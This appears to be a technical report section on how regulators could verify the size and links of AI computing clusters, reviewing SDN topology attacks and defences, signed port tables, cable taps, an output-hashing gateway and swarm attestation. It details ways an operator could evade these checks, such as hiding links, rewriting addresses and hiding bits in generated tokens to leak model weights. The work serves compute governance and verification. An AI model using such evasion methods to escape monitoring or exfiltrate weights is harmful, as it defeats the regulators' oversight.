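A list of encryption keys shows which devices may exchange data, but not how they are cabled. The operator's management software usually has a map of the cables, so a verifier could ask for that map instead of testing every link. How far the verifier can trust the map depends on how the software builds it. Security researchers have studied this most closely in software-defined networking (SDN), in which a central program, the controller, decides how data travels and installs the corresponding rules in the switches. The controller needs an up-to-date map to choose routes, and it builds one from messages that the switches relay.

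### How a controller discovers a link

Most SDN controllers find links with messages in the format of the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), a standard way for network devices to announce themselves to their neighbours. Hong, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks*, describe the procedure, which works as follows for two switches, X and Y:

1. The controller writes an LLDP message containing X's identity and the number of one of its ports, p, and sends it to X.
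2. X sends the message out of port p.
3. Y receives the message on its port q and forwards it to the controller, adding its own identity and q.
4. The controller records a link from port p on X to port q on Y.

A separate message from Y to X establishes the link in the opposite direction. The controller repeats the procedure every few seconds. According to Marin, Bucciol and Conti (2019), in *An In-depth Look Into SDN Topology Discovery Mechanisms*, the controller deletes a link if a switch reports that the port has lost its connection or if the messages stop arriving for some time.

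The controller's only evidence of a cable between switches X and Y is a message that it sent to X and got back from Y. Hong and colleagues point out that this establishes a link only if nobody altered the message and it passed through nothing but switches. They examined eight mainstream controllers and found that all enforced these conditions poorly.

Controllers send discovery messages out of every port, including those that lead to servers, so that they can detect new switches. Malware on a server can therefore read a message, change the port number and send it back. It can also pass the message unchanged to an accomplice elsewhere in the network, which delivers it to another switch. Both attacks, known as link fabrication, make the controller record a link that does not exist. Hong and colleagues demonstrated link fabrication in an emulator and on a small testbed of home routers and PCs.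 They made one controller shut down a genuine port, which cut off its users, and made another send users' traffic through the attacker's machine.

### Signed messages and port types

Hong and colleagues built a defence called TopoGuard into Floodlight, one of the eight controllers. It adds a code to each LLDP message, which the controller computes from the switch's identity and port number using a secret key. A server that changes either value can't compute the matching code, so forgeries fail. Relayed messages still pass because their codes are correct. TopoGuard also computes each code once and reuses it, so an old recorded message would still carry a valid code. A nonce like the one in an attestation report would prevent such replays, but not live relays.

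To detect relays, TopoGuard tracks what is attached to each port. It marks a port as a server port if ordinary traffic arrives directly from a server, and as a switch port if an LLDP message arrives first. It raises an alarm if an LLDP message later arrives on a server port, or server traffic on a switch port. When a port loses its connection, TopoGuard clears the mark, since a technician may plug in something else.

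TopoGuard detected both forged and relayed messages in tests and added little processing time. Computing the code added 0.43 ms to the first round of messages and 0.005 ms to later ones, and checking it took another 0.005 ms. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that sends no traffic of its own looks to the controller like part of a cable. They expected the machine's user to notice if it went silent. That is fair for malware on someone's server, but an operator can install a box that only relays.

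### Comparing byte counts

*SPHINX* (Dhawan, Poddar and colleagues, 2015) presented a different defence at the same conference. It sits between the controller and the switches and reads the messages that pass between them. It allows each port only one neighbour and requires every link to work in both directions, which exposes a false link created by a single server. Two servers working together can satisfy both rules by faking both directions, so SPHINX also checks the traffic.

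Switches regularly report how many bytes of each flow (the traffic between one pair of machines) they have forwarded. SPHINX averages the last four reports from each switch on the flow's route and raises an alarm if a switch's average differs from the running average for the route by more than a factor of 1.045. For example, if a false link discards traffic, the next switch reports too few bytes. Individual switches may report false counts, but Dhawan and colleagues assume that the controller and most switches on the route are honest.

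SPHINX was tested on 14 switches and ten servers, and in emulated networks of up to 10,000 machines. It detected every attack tried, and flagged a false link 66 µs after the offending message arrived. Three recordings of real network traffic caused no false alarms, but eight transfers competing for the same route caused six false alarms in five minutes. SPHINX used at most about 6% of processor time and 14.5% of memory. Its tolerance would let a switch divert about 4% of a flow without triggering an alarm.

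### Relays that behave like cables

Both defences failed against more careful relays. TopoGuard clears a port's mark when the connection drops, and *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks* (Skowyra, Xu and colleagues, 2018) showed that a server can cause this by briefly turning off its network interface. In the experiment, two servers relayed discovery messages over a separate wireless network, and TopoGuard accepted the link. The relay passed on all the traffic, so the byte counts matched and SPHINX accepted the link too. Skowyra and colleagues tested their own version of SPHINX because they couldn't obtain the original, but the weakness follows from the design. Dhawan and colleagues themselves explain that SPHINX raises no alarm when a switch first learns its neighbours.

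Skowyra and colleagues then extended TopoGuard with two checks and called the result TopoGuard+. It raises an alarm if a port goes down or up while a discovery message is travelling through it, which exposes servers that keep resetting their ports. It also measures how long messages take to cross each link. The controller puts an encrypted timestamp in each message and estimates the delay as

T − T_X − T_Y,

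where T is the time from sending the message to getting it back, and T_X and T_Y are the delays between the controller and the two switches. The check fails if the result exceeds Q3 + 3(Q3 − Q1), where a quarter of recent measurements lie below Q1 and three quarters below Q3.

The test used an emulated network with 5 ms links and a 10 ms relay channel. TopoGuard+ flagged every false link. In one logged case, it measured a delay of 22 ms, above the threshold of 14 ms. Genuine links occasionally reached 12 ms, so false alarms are possible. Skowyra and colleagues consider an isolated false alarm harmless, because controllers delete a link only after 10 to 35 seconds without confirmation.

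These delays are very long for a data centre. The threshold is 9 ms above the delay of a normal link, which is enough time for a signal to travel through about 1,800 km of fibre. Skowyra and colleagues also exclude relays with dedicated forwarding hardware, such as a laser link, which a cluster operator could easily afford. Distance bounding addresses the same problem with far smaller margins, but the slow and variable response times of GPUs make it difficult.

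The overhead of TopoGuard+ could also matter more in a large cluster. TopoGuard+ adds 0.134 ms for each message the controller sends and 0.299 ms for each it receives. A network of 1,000 switches, each with 64 ports leading to other switches, needs 64,000 messages per round. With a round every 15 seconds, Floodlight's usual interval, the extra processing would take about 28 seconds per round. That would occupy nearly two processor cores, though better software could presumably reduce it.

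Marin and colleagues later found six vulnerabilities in four defences, including TopoGuard and TopoGuard+. They also found two new attacks on Floodlight's own topology services, and concluded that eliminating them entirely would require major changes to Floodlight. SPV, another of the four defences, sends probe messages through the network to find false links. It allows for a few dishonest switches but relies on an honest controller. *Combination Attacks and Defenses on SDN Topology Discovery* likewise reports that hazards remain despite the earlier defences.

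| Check | What it detects | What gets past it | Assumption about switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages (TopoGuard) | Forged or altered messages | Relayed messages | All honest |
| Port types (TopoGuard) | Relays by machines that also send ordinary traffic | Silent relays, port resets | All honest |
| Port-reset alarm (TopoGuard+) | Resets during discovery | Relays over a separate channel | All honest |
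| Latency (TopoGuard+) | Relays much slower than genuine links | Fast relay hardware | All honest |
| Byte counts (SPHINX) | False links that lose or add traffic | Relays that pass everything on | Most on each route honest |

### When the operator runs the controller

All of these defences protect an honest controller from other parties. In a cluster that a regulator wants to inspect, the operator may run the controller and could then edit the map directly, without forging any messages. *Preventing Malicious SDN Applications From Hiding Adverse Network Manipulations* (Röpke and Holz, 2018) considers a related case, in which malicious software infects the controller and the attacker wants to hide the network's true state. An operator with an undisclosed link would also want to hide the network's true state, and would have much better access to the controller.

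TopoGuard's signatures don't protect against a dishonest operator, because the secret key is in the controller and the operator can sign whatever it likes. Port types are just records the controller keeps. Latency checks use the controller's clock and compare each link with others that the operator also controls.

Signatures would help again if the switches and accelerators signed the discovery messages with their own attestation keys and the verifier supplied a nonce. That is the signed neighbour exchange described earlier, so the verifier would still need a bandwidth challenge to detect slow relays.

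The byte-count check adapts best, because anyone with the switches' reports can repeat it. Three things would have to change:

- The switches would have to sign their reports for the verifier. Otherwise, the operator could alter them on the way.
- The verifier could not use SPHINX's idea of a correct route, which comes from the rules that the controller installs. It could still compare the bytes that leave one end of a cable with those that arrive at the other.
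- Counting honest switches gives little assurance when one party owns them all, since an operator that can alter the firmware of one switch can probably alter the rest. The verifier would have to rely on attestation of each switch's firmware instead.

The tolerance would also have to be much tighter than SPHINX's 4.3%. On the 1.6 Tbit/s cable between the two buildings in the earlier example, 4.3% is 69 Gbit/s, nearly three times the bandwidth limit in the superintelligence draft. SPHINX needs this tolerance partly because its reports cover a few seconds and arrive at different times. A verifier could instead compare totals for a whole day, so that timing differences of a few seconds would hardly matter.

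A verifier could instead attest the controller, for example by requiring it to run in a confidential virtual machine with approved software. This would largely restore the SDN papers' assumption that the controller is honest. But the operator would still decide which switches connect to that controller, and could run part of the network with a different one.

Hong and colleagues considered using a fixed list of links, but rejected it as tedious to maintain, error-prone and unsuitable for networks that change often. Dhawan and colleagues let administrators declare which ports a particular link should use. A fixed list may suit AI clusters better than it suited Hong and colleagues' networks, because a cluster follows a wiring plan and changes mostly during repairs. The operator could file the plan in advance, and the verifier could ask the operator to explain any difference between the plan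 and the map. This check would miss a link that the operator left out of both.

### Leaving a link out

An SDN attacker invents links to attract traffic. A cluster operator who wants to stay below a size threshold has more reason to omit links, because omitting them can split a large cluster into several small ones, while adding a link can only merge clusters. Inventing a link helps mainly if the operator wants to pass off chips that are elsewhere as members of the declared cluster.

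Suppose eight 200 Gbit/s lines connect the two buildings, each with 8,000 GPUs, and the threshold for a link is 100 Gbit/s. If the operator hides seven of the lines, the map still shows one cluster of 16,000 GPUs, and it shows two clusters of 8,000 only if the operator hides all eight. An operator can join two groups on the map with one false link, but has to hide every fast link between two groups to separate them.

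Hiding links from automatic discovery is easy because the controller only records a link when discovery messages arrive over it. A port whose messages never arrive looks the same whether it has no cable or something discards the messages. Hong and colleagues mention that Floodlight and OpenDaylight have a setting that blocks discovery on chosen ports, which administrators can use for ports that lead to servers. An operator could apply it to the ports on the lines between the buildings and install the routing rules by hand.

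None of the TopoGuard alarms would go off, because they examine only links that appear. The latency check in TopoGuard+ could even help the operator. It can block a link that seems too slow, so the operator could keep a fast cable off the map by delaying only its discovery messages. *Software-Defined Networks Topology Discovery Security and Drawbacks* (Ali, Muhammed and colleagues, 2025) lists link removal and false reports of link failures among the attacks on SDN, but the purposes it describes are disrupting communication and rerouting traffic, not hiding how much computing power is connected.

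Byte counts are again the most useful of these checks, provided each switch signs the count for every port, including those with no link on the map. If a supposedly unused port has sent 500 terabytes in a day, something is connected to it. A hidden cable has a port at each end, so the operator would have to suppress or falsify both counts. Omitting one switch from the map would not be enough, because the other switch would still report the traffic.

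## Network switches, network cards and taps as witnesses

Signed byte counts can expose a hidden cable only if the equipment at its ends can sign them. In the scale-out network, that equipment is the switches and network cards. NVIDIA's recent switches and cards can already sign evidence about their firmware, but not about their neighbours or traffic.

### What each device can report

An InfiniBand network has a central map by design. Each subnet, a part of the network that is managed together, needs a program called a subnet manager. According to O'Reilly's *InfiniBand Network Architecture*, this program discovers the topology, gives every port an address, establishes the possible paths between machines and regularly scans for changes. It queries one switch, then that switch's neighbours, and continues until it has found every device. Misguided Engineering's *Fabric Initialization*, an unsigned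 online guide, lists the data it gathers, including each device's unique identifier, its port numbers, and the width (number of parallel lanes) and per-lane speed of its links. Multiplying width by speed gives a link's nominal bandwidth, so the map contains the nodes, links and bandwidths that the graph definition of a cluster needs.

However, the operator runs the subnet manager. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* explains that OpenSM, a subnet manager for NVIDIA's InfiniBand equipment, attaches to one port on a server and configures only the network behind it. An operator with two subnets therefore has two maps and could submit only one, even if every server has cards in both. NVIDIA also documents a mode in which OpenSM takes the links from a configuration file, which the operator can edit.

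UFM, NVIDIA's management software for InfiniBand, periodically compares the current topology with a master copy. The operator can upload the master or select the current topology as the master. Debian's *IBTOPODIFF(1)* describes a smaller tool that compares a list of expected links with a list of discovered ones. Either tool could automatically compare the discovered links with a filed wiring plan, but the operator would still supply the list of discovered links.

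An Ethernet switch has only its neighbours' announcements and the status, speed and byte count of each of its own ports. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data centres use different topologies and equipment from different suppliers, which may come with different management tools. This can make it awkward to combine the switches' data across a data centre.

A network card has information about even less of the network, since it handles only its own server's traffic. But it can count how much data the server sends to each destination, and any data the server sends over the scale-out network must pass through one of its cards.

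### Signatures that cover firmware

NVIDIA's attestation for network devices covers the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 cards and BlueField-3, a card with its own processors. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists up to 18 entries in a card's signed report. Ten are hashes of firmware or of firmware and hardware settings, four are version numbers, two identify the device, one is the version of the report format, and one is a reserved field. No entry lists a neighbour, a link or an amount of traffic.

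NVIDIA publishes no reference value for one of the hashes, which covers the individual card's hardware configuration. A regulator could record this hash on its first visit and check later whether it had changed. For the older ConnectX-7, NVIDIA's reference values consist of a version field and four firmware hashes, one for each stage of start-up.

NVIDIA's list of supported devices includes no InfiniBand switch chip. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches describes a TPM that records how the switch's own computer started up. Register 0 covers the platform firmware, register 4 the boot loader and kernel, and register 7 the certificates that determine which software may start. None of these registers covers the firmware of the chip that forwards the data. An administrator can request a signed quote of chosen registers with a nonce of up to 512 bits, so a regulator could supply the nonce.

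The regulator also needs correct values to compare with the quote. NVIDIA (2025) supplied reference values for registers 0 and 7 of the TPM in its NVLink switch trays, but not for register 4, which records the boot loader and kernel. If the same is true of InfiniBand switches, the regulator would have to calculate the correct value for register 4 from NVIDIA's software.

The switch's TPM evidence does not include its neighbour table or traffic counts. In NVIDIA's manual, the attestation chapter covers only the TPM, and neighbour discovery and telemetry have separate chapters. Software could hash the neighbour table into a spare TPM register, and the next signed quote would then cover that hash. But the measured boot ends with the kernel, so the quote would not show which program computed the hash, and an operator with administrator rights could insert the hash of an invented table. To prevent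 this, the manufacturer would have to supply firmware that builds and signs the table, and that the operator can't change without altering the measurements.

### Matching the two ends of every link

Suppose manufacturers made every network card and switch sign the verifier's nonce together with a table listing the neighbour, speed and byte count of each of its ports. In an example network, servers A and B connect to switch P, servers C and D connect to switch Q, and a cable joins P and Q.

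| Device | Port 1 leads to | Port 2 leads to | Port 3 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P, port 1 | | |
| B | P, port 2 | | |
| C | Q, port 1 | | |
| D | Q, port 2 | | |
| P | A, port 1 | B, port 1 | Q, port 3 |
| Q | C, port 1 | D, port 1 | P, port 3 |

The verifier checks that every entry has a matching entry at the other end. If P's table lists port 3 of Q on its port 3, then Q's table has to list port 3 of P on its port 3. The five links produce ten entries, and an operator could try to falsify them in several ways:

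| What the operator does | Devices with false tables | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the link between P and Q from P's table | P | Yes, because Q still lists it |
| Adds a link to a fifth server that doesn't exist to P's table | P | Yes, because the fifth server sends no table |
| Lowers the speed of the link to Q in P's table | P | Yes, because Q reports a different speed |
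| Removes the link from both switches' tables | P and Q | No |
| Removes the link from P's table and submits nothing from Q, C and D | P | No |
| Puts an undeclared switch on the cable between A and P that forwards their messages | None | No |

The check detects the first three changes but can't show which end is false, so an inspector has to examine the cable. The fifth row is the most worrying for a regulator, because a single false table can hide half the cluster if the other half doesn't respond. The verifier could prevent this with a complete list of the devices that have to respond, but then it would not need the check to learn the cluster's size.

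Byte counts may not help here. Suppose A sends 10 terabytes to C and gets 10 back, and B does the same with D. P's port 3 then carries 20 terabytes each way, which P leaves out of its table. On its other two ports, P takes in 20 terabytes and sends out 20, as it would if A and B had only exchanged data with each other. Traffic from joint training tends to balance this way because each side sends an update and receives one.

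If the cards count traffic by destination, A's card will report that it sent 10 terabytes to C. The operator could get around this by making P rewrite addresses. Data that A addresses to B would go to C, and data from D would reach B as though it came from A. The counts at A and B would agree, and only the contents of the data sent and received would differ.

In the two-building example, all the lines between the buildings might end at one switch on each side, so random inspections could easily miss the two altered switches, just as they could miss a few altered accelerators. Inspectors would do better to start with switches that report unused fast ports, because a hidden cable has to end in a port that its switch either reports as unused or leaves out of the table.

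### Taps on the network cables

A network tap is a separate device that records the data passing over a connection, so it doesn't depend on the operator's firmware. Baker and colleagues consider two places to install taps. Tapping the links of individual accelerators would mean modifying NVLink or the connection between a chip and its memory, which are proprietary, tightly packaged and carry terabytes per second. Tapping the connections between servers or racks is easier because they carry around 100 gigabytes per second and use more open and modular equipment, but taps there miss whatever happens inside the server or rack.

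Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol in which taps log random samples of the data entering and leaving the accelerators, including the programs that run on them. At 100 gigabytes per second, recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Chips that both sides have secured then re-run some of the sampled programs and check whether the logs fit the operator's declared code. Baker and colleagues call this last check an unsolved problem.

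Verifying topology requires much less analysis. Each tap could hash the contents of every packet with a secret key shared by all the taps, and log only the hashes that start with 20 zero bits. All the taps would then pick the same packets, about one in a million. At 100 gigabytes per second and 4 kilobytes per packet, that is about 23 packets a second. In the example, the hashes from the tap on A's cable would not match those from the tap on B's cable, which would expose the rewritten addresses even though the counts agree. Some switches complicate this by adding up the GPUs' results on the way, which changes the packets' contents.

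Encryption is a serious problem for Baker and colleagues' protocol because the taps record only unreadable data. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to chips that the operator supervises, or turning off confidential computing during normal operation. Matching hashes does not require the keys if the data is encrypted all the way from one server's network card to the other's, since the encrypted packet doesn't change on the way.

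The operator also has reason to distrust the taps, which could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose simple open-source designs, scans, complete disassembly of a random sample, and physical limits on what the taps can transmit. The verifier would want a trusted supply chain and tamper-evident enclosures. Using one tap per accelerator would require manufacturing and installing millions of them, while one per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

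Taps also can't detect untapped cables. Inspectors have to find the cables first, and cameras or regular visits have to ensure nobody adds more.

### Hashing the data centre's outside connection

Instead of monitoring thousands of cables inside a data centre, a verifier could monitor the few that leave it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway through which all traffic has to pass, placed just inside the point where the encryption used on the internet ends. Data leaving the site goes through four steps:

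1. The operator and the verifier each contribute random numbers. Both commit to their numbers before revealing them, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
2. A component called an active warden uses these numbers to overwrite parts of the packet headers where the operator could hide messages. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right machine.
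3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.
4. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

Neither the operator nor the verifier has to trust the other's processors, because passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of the other's output to check. The hashes also pass through a timing device that the operator controls, so that the verifier's hash processor can't leak secrets by varying when it sends them.

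The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. The facility re-runs the computation to check that the declared work produced that data. If the operator misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the outgoing traffic from 100,000 Hopper GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At about 200 bytes sent per token, the total is 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, per second. Twelve hashing circuits could handle 410 Gbit/s and would take up about 13% of a reconfigurable chip that costs around $4,000. Storing a year of this traffic would require 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives. In the worst case, with one hash per packet, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes.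 One hash per 150 packets would reduce this to 1.3 petabytes, but the facility would have to re-run more work for each challenge.

Hashing the 1.6 Tbit/s that one building sends to the other in the earlier example would take 47 of these circuits, or about half of that chip's logic, although the chip would probably run out of network ports first.

The gateway helps most with the claim that no fast link leaves the group, which signed tables can't support. If all outside traffic passes through the gateway, the operator can't exchange training updates with another site at full speed without leaving hashes that the operator has to explain. But the gateway does not reveal how the chips inside are connected, or whether they did secret work whose results never left. Cankaya and colleagues also leave undeclared data centres out of scope.

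The largest remaining leak is in the text that the models generate. AI chips' calculations vary slightly at random, which makes it hard to reproduce an output exactly, so an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token without being caught by the re-run. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to about 40 Mbit/s, five times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for a fixed set. At that speed, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, and the update of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take almost two days. The estimate assumes that every GPU is generating text, so a cluster that used half its GPUs for secret training would have only half this bandwidth. Cankaya and colleagues expect that making the calculations reproducible could remove most of this leak. An operator that disguised messages as hardware failures could send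 only about one kilobit a day.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. Their software simulation ran at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 1/8,000 of the speed needed, though they point to existing hardware that performs the individual steps at 100 Gbit/s or more. The design also depends on physical monitoring to rule out other ways for data to leave, such as a radio transmitter or an unlisted fibre.

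### Choosing between the sources of evidence

| Source | Independence from the operator | Coverage | Cost | Information exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet manager and management software | None, because the operator runs them | A whole subnet | Almost none | Network layout |
| Signed port tables from switches and cards | Depends on firmware that the operator can't alter | Links of the devices that report | New firmware from each manufacturer | Layout and traffic volumes |
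| Taps on cables | High, if both sides have vetted the taps | Tapped cables only | Up to millions of devices | Samples of models and data, or only hashes |
| Gateway on the outside connection | High, with no processor that both sides must trust | Everything that enters or leaves the site | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration, plus storage | Hashes, with the data itself staying in a secure facility |

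Hashes can reveal confidential information if the data behind them is short. If each packet held one token and had its own hash, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the one the operator sent. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this by hashing a group of packets together.

A regulator enforcing a size limit would probably get the best value from combining a gateway at the edge of the site with signed port tables inside it. The tables need no new hardware, and the gateway makes it much harder to use a hidden cable to another building. Neither would detect a second, undeclared network inside the same building with its own switches and no connection to the first, so inspectors would have to physically search for its machines.

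## Collective attestation through a tree of devices

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce at least that many signed reports, and someone has to collect and check them. Researchers faced the same problem in the 2010s, with much weaker hardware, in the Internet of Things (cheap connected devices such as sensors, smart meters and factory controllers). They had the devices check one another and pass on a summary, so that the verifier handles one short result. They call a large group of such devices a swarm. Rabbani, Vliegen and colleagues explain in *SHeLA* that each device in a swarm acts as both attester and verifier, typically in a spanning tree, which is a set of links that reaches every device without forming a loop.

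### Enrolment, tree and counts in SEDA

In *SEDA*, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015) proposed what they believed was the first attestation scheme for large swarms of devices. Each device enrols once, in two steps. First, the swarm's operator installs the software and gives the device a signing key, a certificate for that key, and a certificate for the hash of the approved software. The device then exchanges certificates with each neighbour. The two agree on a secret key, and each stores the hash of the other's approved software.

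To attest the swarm:

1. The verifier picks any device as the root of the tree and sends it a nonce.
2. The root creates a session number and sends it to its neighbours, each with a fresh nonce.
3. A device that receives the session number for the first time treats the sender as its parent and passes the request on to its other neighbours. If the number arrives again from someone else, the device replies that it is already taking part, which prevents double counting.
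4. When its own children have answered, the device sends its parent a fresh measurement of its software and two counts of the devices below it in the tree. One count, β, covers the devices with correct software, and the other, τ, covers all of them. The device authenticates both messages with the key it shares with its parent.
5. The parent checks the child's measurement against the stored hash and adds the child's counts to its own.
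6. The root signs its totals, its own software hash and the verifier's nonce, and sends them to the verifier.

If b is 1 for a child with correct software and 0 otherwise, a parent's totals are

β = Σ (b + β of the child) and τ = Σ (1 + τ of the child),

where the sums run over its children. The verifier accepts the swarm if the signature is valid and β = τ = s − 1, where s is the number of devices. It therefore needs to know how many devices there are, but not how they are connected or what software each one runs. Asokan and colleagues see this as an advantage for a factory that lets an outside maintenance company check its machines without revealing their setup. An AI company might like it for the same reason.

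Only the root has to produce a digital signature. The other devices use authentication codes, short tags that anyone with the shared key can compute and check, which take far less work. The difference is large on the two security designs for small processors that Asokan and colleagues used:

| Operation | SMART, 8 MHz | TrustLite, 24 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| One authentication code | 48 ms | 0.3 ms |
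| One signature | 57 s (estimated) | 0.35 s |
| All the work of a device with a parent and eight children | 2.1 s | 36 ms |

A device with nine neighbours sends at most 572 bytes and receives at most 668. Asokan and colleagues used timings like these to simulate swarms of up to a million devices, with a 20 ms delay on each wireless link. With between two and twelve children per device, a full run took less than 1.6 seconds on TrustLite and less than 25 seconds on SMART. The SMART result can't include the root's signature, which they estimate would take 57 seconds. The simulations leave out enrolment and the verifier's work.

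### Tree arithmetic

If every device has k children, a tree with L levels below the root has room for

k + k² + … + k^L = (k^(L+1) − k) / (k − 1)

devices. With eight children each, five levels hold 37,448 devices and six hold 299,592, so a swarm of 100,000 needs six levels. The root handles eight messages instead of 100,000, and no other device receives more than eight reports from below.

| Children per device | Levels needed for 100,000 devices | Reports the root receives |
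|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 72 | 3 | 72 |
| 316 | 2 | 316 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

The tree divides the checking among all the devices, which can do much of it at the same time. The total number of reports stays the same, since every device still sends one to its parent. More children make the tree shallower but give each parent more to do. On SMART, the fastest trees had two neighbours per device in swarms of 10 or 100 devices, and four in swarms of 1,000 or 10,000. A SMART device with a million direct neighbours would need about three days to check them all.

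A GPU cluster already has a suitable hierarchy. 100,000 GPUs would fill 1,389 NVL72 racks. Each server could check its four GPUs, one device in each rack could check the 18 servers, and 38 group leaders could each check up to 37 racks. The tree would have four levels below the root, and no device would handle more than 38 reports.

### From one bit to a full topology

The verifier learns from SEDA's two counts how many devices passed, but not which ones. Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, in *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (2017), rank the possible results on a scale they call the quality of swarm attestation. The last column matches each level to the claims about a GPU cluster's membership, size and links.

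| Level | What the verifier receives | What it supports for a GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | One yes or no for the whole swarm | None of the claims by itself, though it can confirm a list or number that the verifier already has |
| Intermediate | For example, the number of devices that passed | At least N chips, unless another cluster has counted some of the same ones |
| List | The identity of every device that passed | Membership and at least N chips, with a check for duplicates across sites |
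| Full | The list and the connections between devices | Also which devices are connected, but not at what bandwidth |

As with individual reports, no level supports the claim that a cluster has *at most* N chips.

The evidence for membership is also weaker in a data centre than in a wireless swarm. A small radio device can only communicate with its direct neighbours, so its reply to one of them is some evidence that it is nearby. In a data centre, the operator can relay a neighbour's request anywhere, so a tree doesn't remove the need for link tests.

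Carpent and colleagues designed two protocols, LISA-α and LISA-s. In LISA-α, every device produces its own report and the others only forward it, so the verifier checks each report itself. In LISA-s, parents check their children's reports and forward only a list of the devices that passed. A parent must wait for its children's reports before it measures its own memory, because otherwise malware could infect it between the measurement and the sending of the combined report.

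Carpent and colleagues compared the protocols on emulated wireless networks of 5 to 40 devices, with delays in place of the cryptography. LISA-s took two to eight times as long as LISA-α because its devices spend much of the run waiting. At 40 devices, however, LISA-α sent about three times as much data, and this gap grows with the swarm. In an eight-way tree of 100,000 devices, each device directly below the root has about 12,500 devices in its branch, including itself. By Carpent and colleagues' formulas, it would send about 1 megabyte in LISA-α and 50 kilobytes in LISA-s.

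Either protocol can also report the tree's structure. In LISA-α, each device adds its parent's name to its report. But it copies that name from the request it received, and the request doesn't authenticate its sender, so an attacker could insert another name and make the report show a link that does not exist. Carpent and colleagues propose fixing this by having each sender authenticate its own name.

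Even then, the reported topology includes only the links in the tree. In an NVL72 rack, a spanning tree over the 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips uses 89 of the 1,296 links between them, or about 7%. If those links are real and fast, they show that the devices form one connected group, but not that the group is isolated.

### Attesting only some of the devices

Both LISA protocols involve every device in every run. For very large swarms, Asokan and colleagues suggest attesting a random sample instead. They calculate that in a swarm of about 100,000 devices, a 9% sample is enough for 95% confidence with a margin of one percentage point, which still allows for up to 1,000 altered devices. If an operator had altered only ten, a 9% sample would have about a 61% chance of including at least one.

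*WISE* (Ammar, Washha and Crispo, 2018) selects the devices most likely to be compromised for attestation. The verifier keeps each device's attestation history, and a statistical model uses this and the records of similar and neighbouring devices to estimate which devices are probably infected with malware. Every device also has a maximum time it can go without attestation. In simulated networks of 1,000 to 10,000 devices, where attacks hit up to 30% of the devices at random, attesting at least 20% of the devices per round found about 45% of the compromised ones on average. Attesting a random 20% would be expected to find about 20%.

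This works against malware that spreads in patterns, but a cluster operator could study the pattern of checks, keep a clean record for a year, and then alter the chips that the model rates as safe. A regulator would do better to choose which chips to check at random and keep only WISE's limit on the time between checks.

### How the assumptions change in a data centre

The published tests of SEDA, LISA and WISE provide no measurements for accelerators. Asokan and colleagues simulated small embedded processors, Carpent and colleagues based their delays on a Raspberry Pi 2 (a hobbyist computer), and Ammar and colleagues built a network of 12 Raspberry Pi, Arduino and similar boards before simulating larger ones. The more recent *Swarm-Net* (2024) is also a scheme for Internet-of-Things swarms. It uses a neural network to detect malicious firmware from the contents of devices' memory and the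 connections between them, partly to avoid needing a copy of the correct firmware, which manufacturers may not release. This could interest a regulator that can't inspect NVIDIA's firmware, but a statistical judgement that a chip looks normal is much weaker evidence than a matching hash, especially against an owner who can practise evading detection on the same chips.

NVIDIA's tool for the eight-GPU Hopper server collects every report in one place, without a tree. Whether a tree would be worth adding depends on which of the swarm researchers' assumptions still hold:

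| | Internet-of-Things swarm | GPU cluster under inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power | Microcontrollers that may need seconds to sign | Chips that already sign their own reports |
| Network | Slow wireless links | Hundreds of gigabits per second for each GPU |
| Power | Often a battery | Mains electricity |
| Layout | May change between runs | Fixed cables that change mostly during repairs |
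| Number of devices | The verifier knows it | The verifier is trying to find it out |
| Operator | Trusted to certify devices and software | Possibly the attacker |
| Typical attack | Remote malware | Physical tampering by the owner |

The first four rows make collective attestation easier. If a GPU's report and certificates take up 10 kilobytes, those of 100,000 GPUs add up to 1 gigabyte, which a 400 Gbit/s network card can send in 0.02 seconds and a 10 Gbit/s internet connection in 0.8 seconds. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) describes attesting a large cloud network one node at a time as infeasible, but a verifier can challenge all the GPUs at once and receive their reports directly. So the data that LISA-s saves by giving up separate reports from every device matters very little in a data centre. A tree is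 still useful for reducing the verifier's work and hiding the cluster's layout.

The last three rows are more serious. In SEDA, the operator issues the certificates, so it could deceive the verifier by certifying altered software. For GPUs, the manufacturer could issue them instead. But NVIDIA certifies every customer's GPUs, so its certificates would show only that a device is genuine, while SEDA's operator certificates also show that it belongs to a particular swarm.

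Attestation protocols usually ignore physical attacks because defending against them is infeasible in most settings, according to *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020). Asokan and colleagues add that some swarms, such as those in ships or satellites, are out of an attacker's reach. *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation*, however, argues that SEDA's assumption of a software-only attacker is unrealistic even for large deployments of ordinary devices. The assumption is wrong for a cluster whose owner can physically reach every chip.

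### One dishonest device inside the tree

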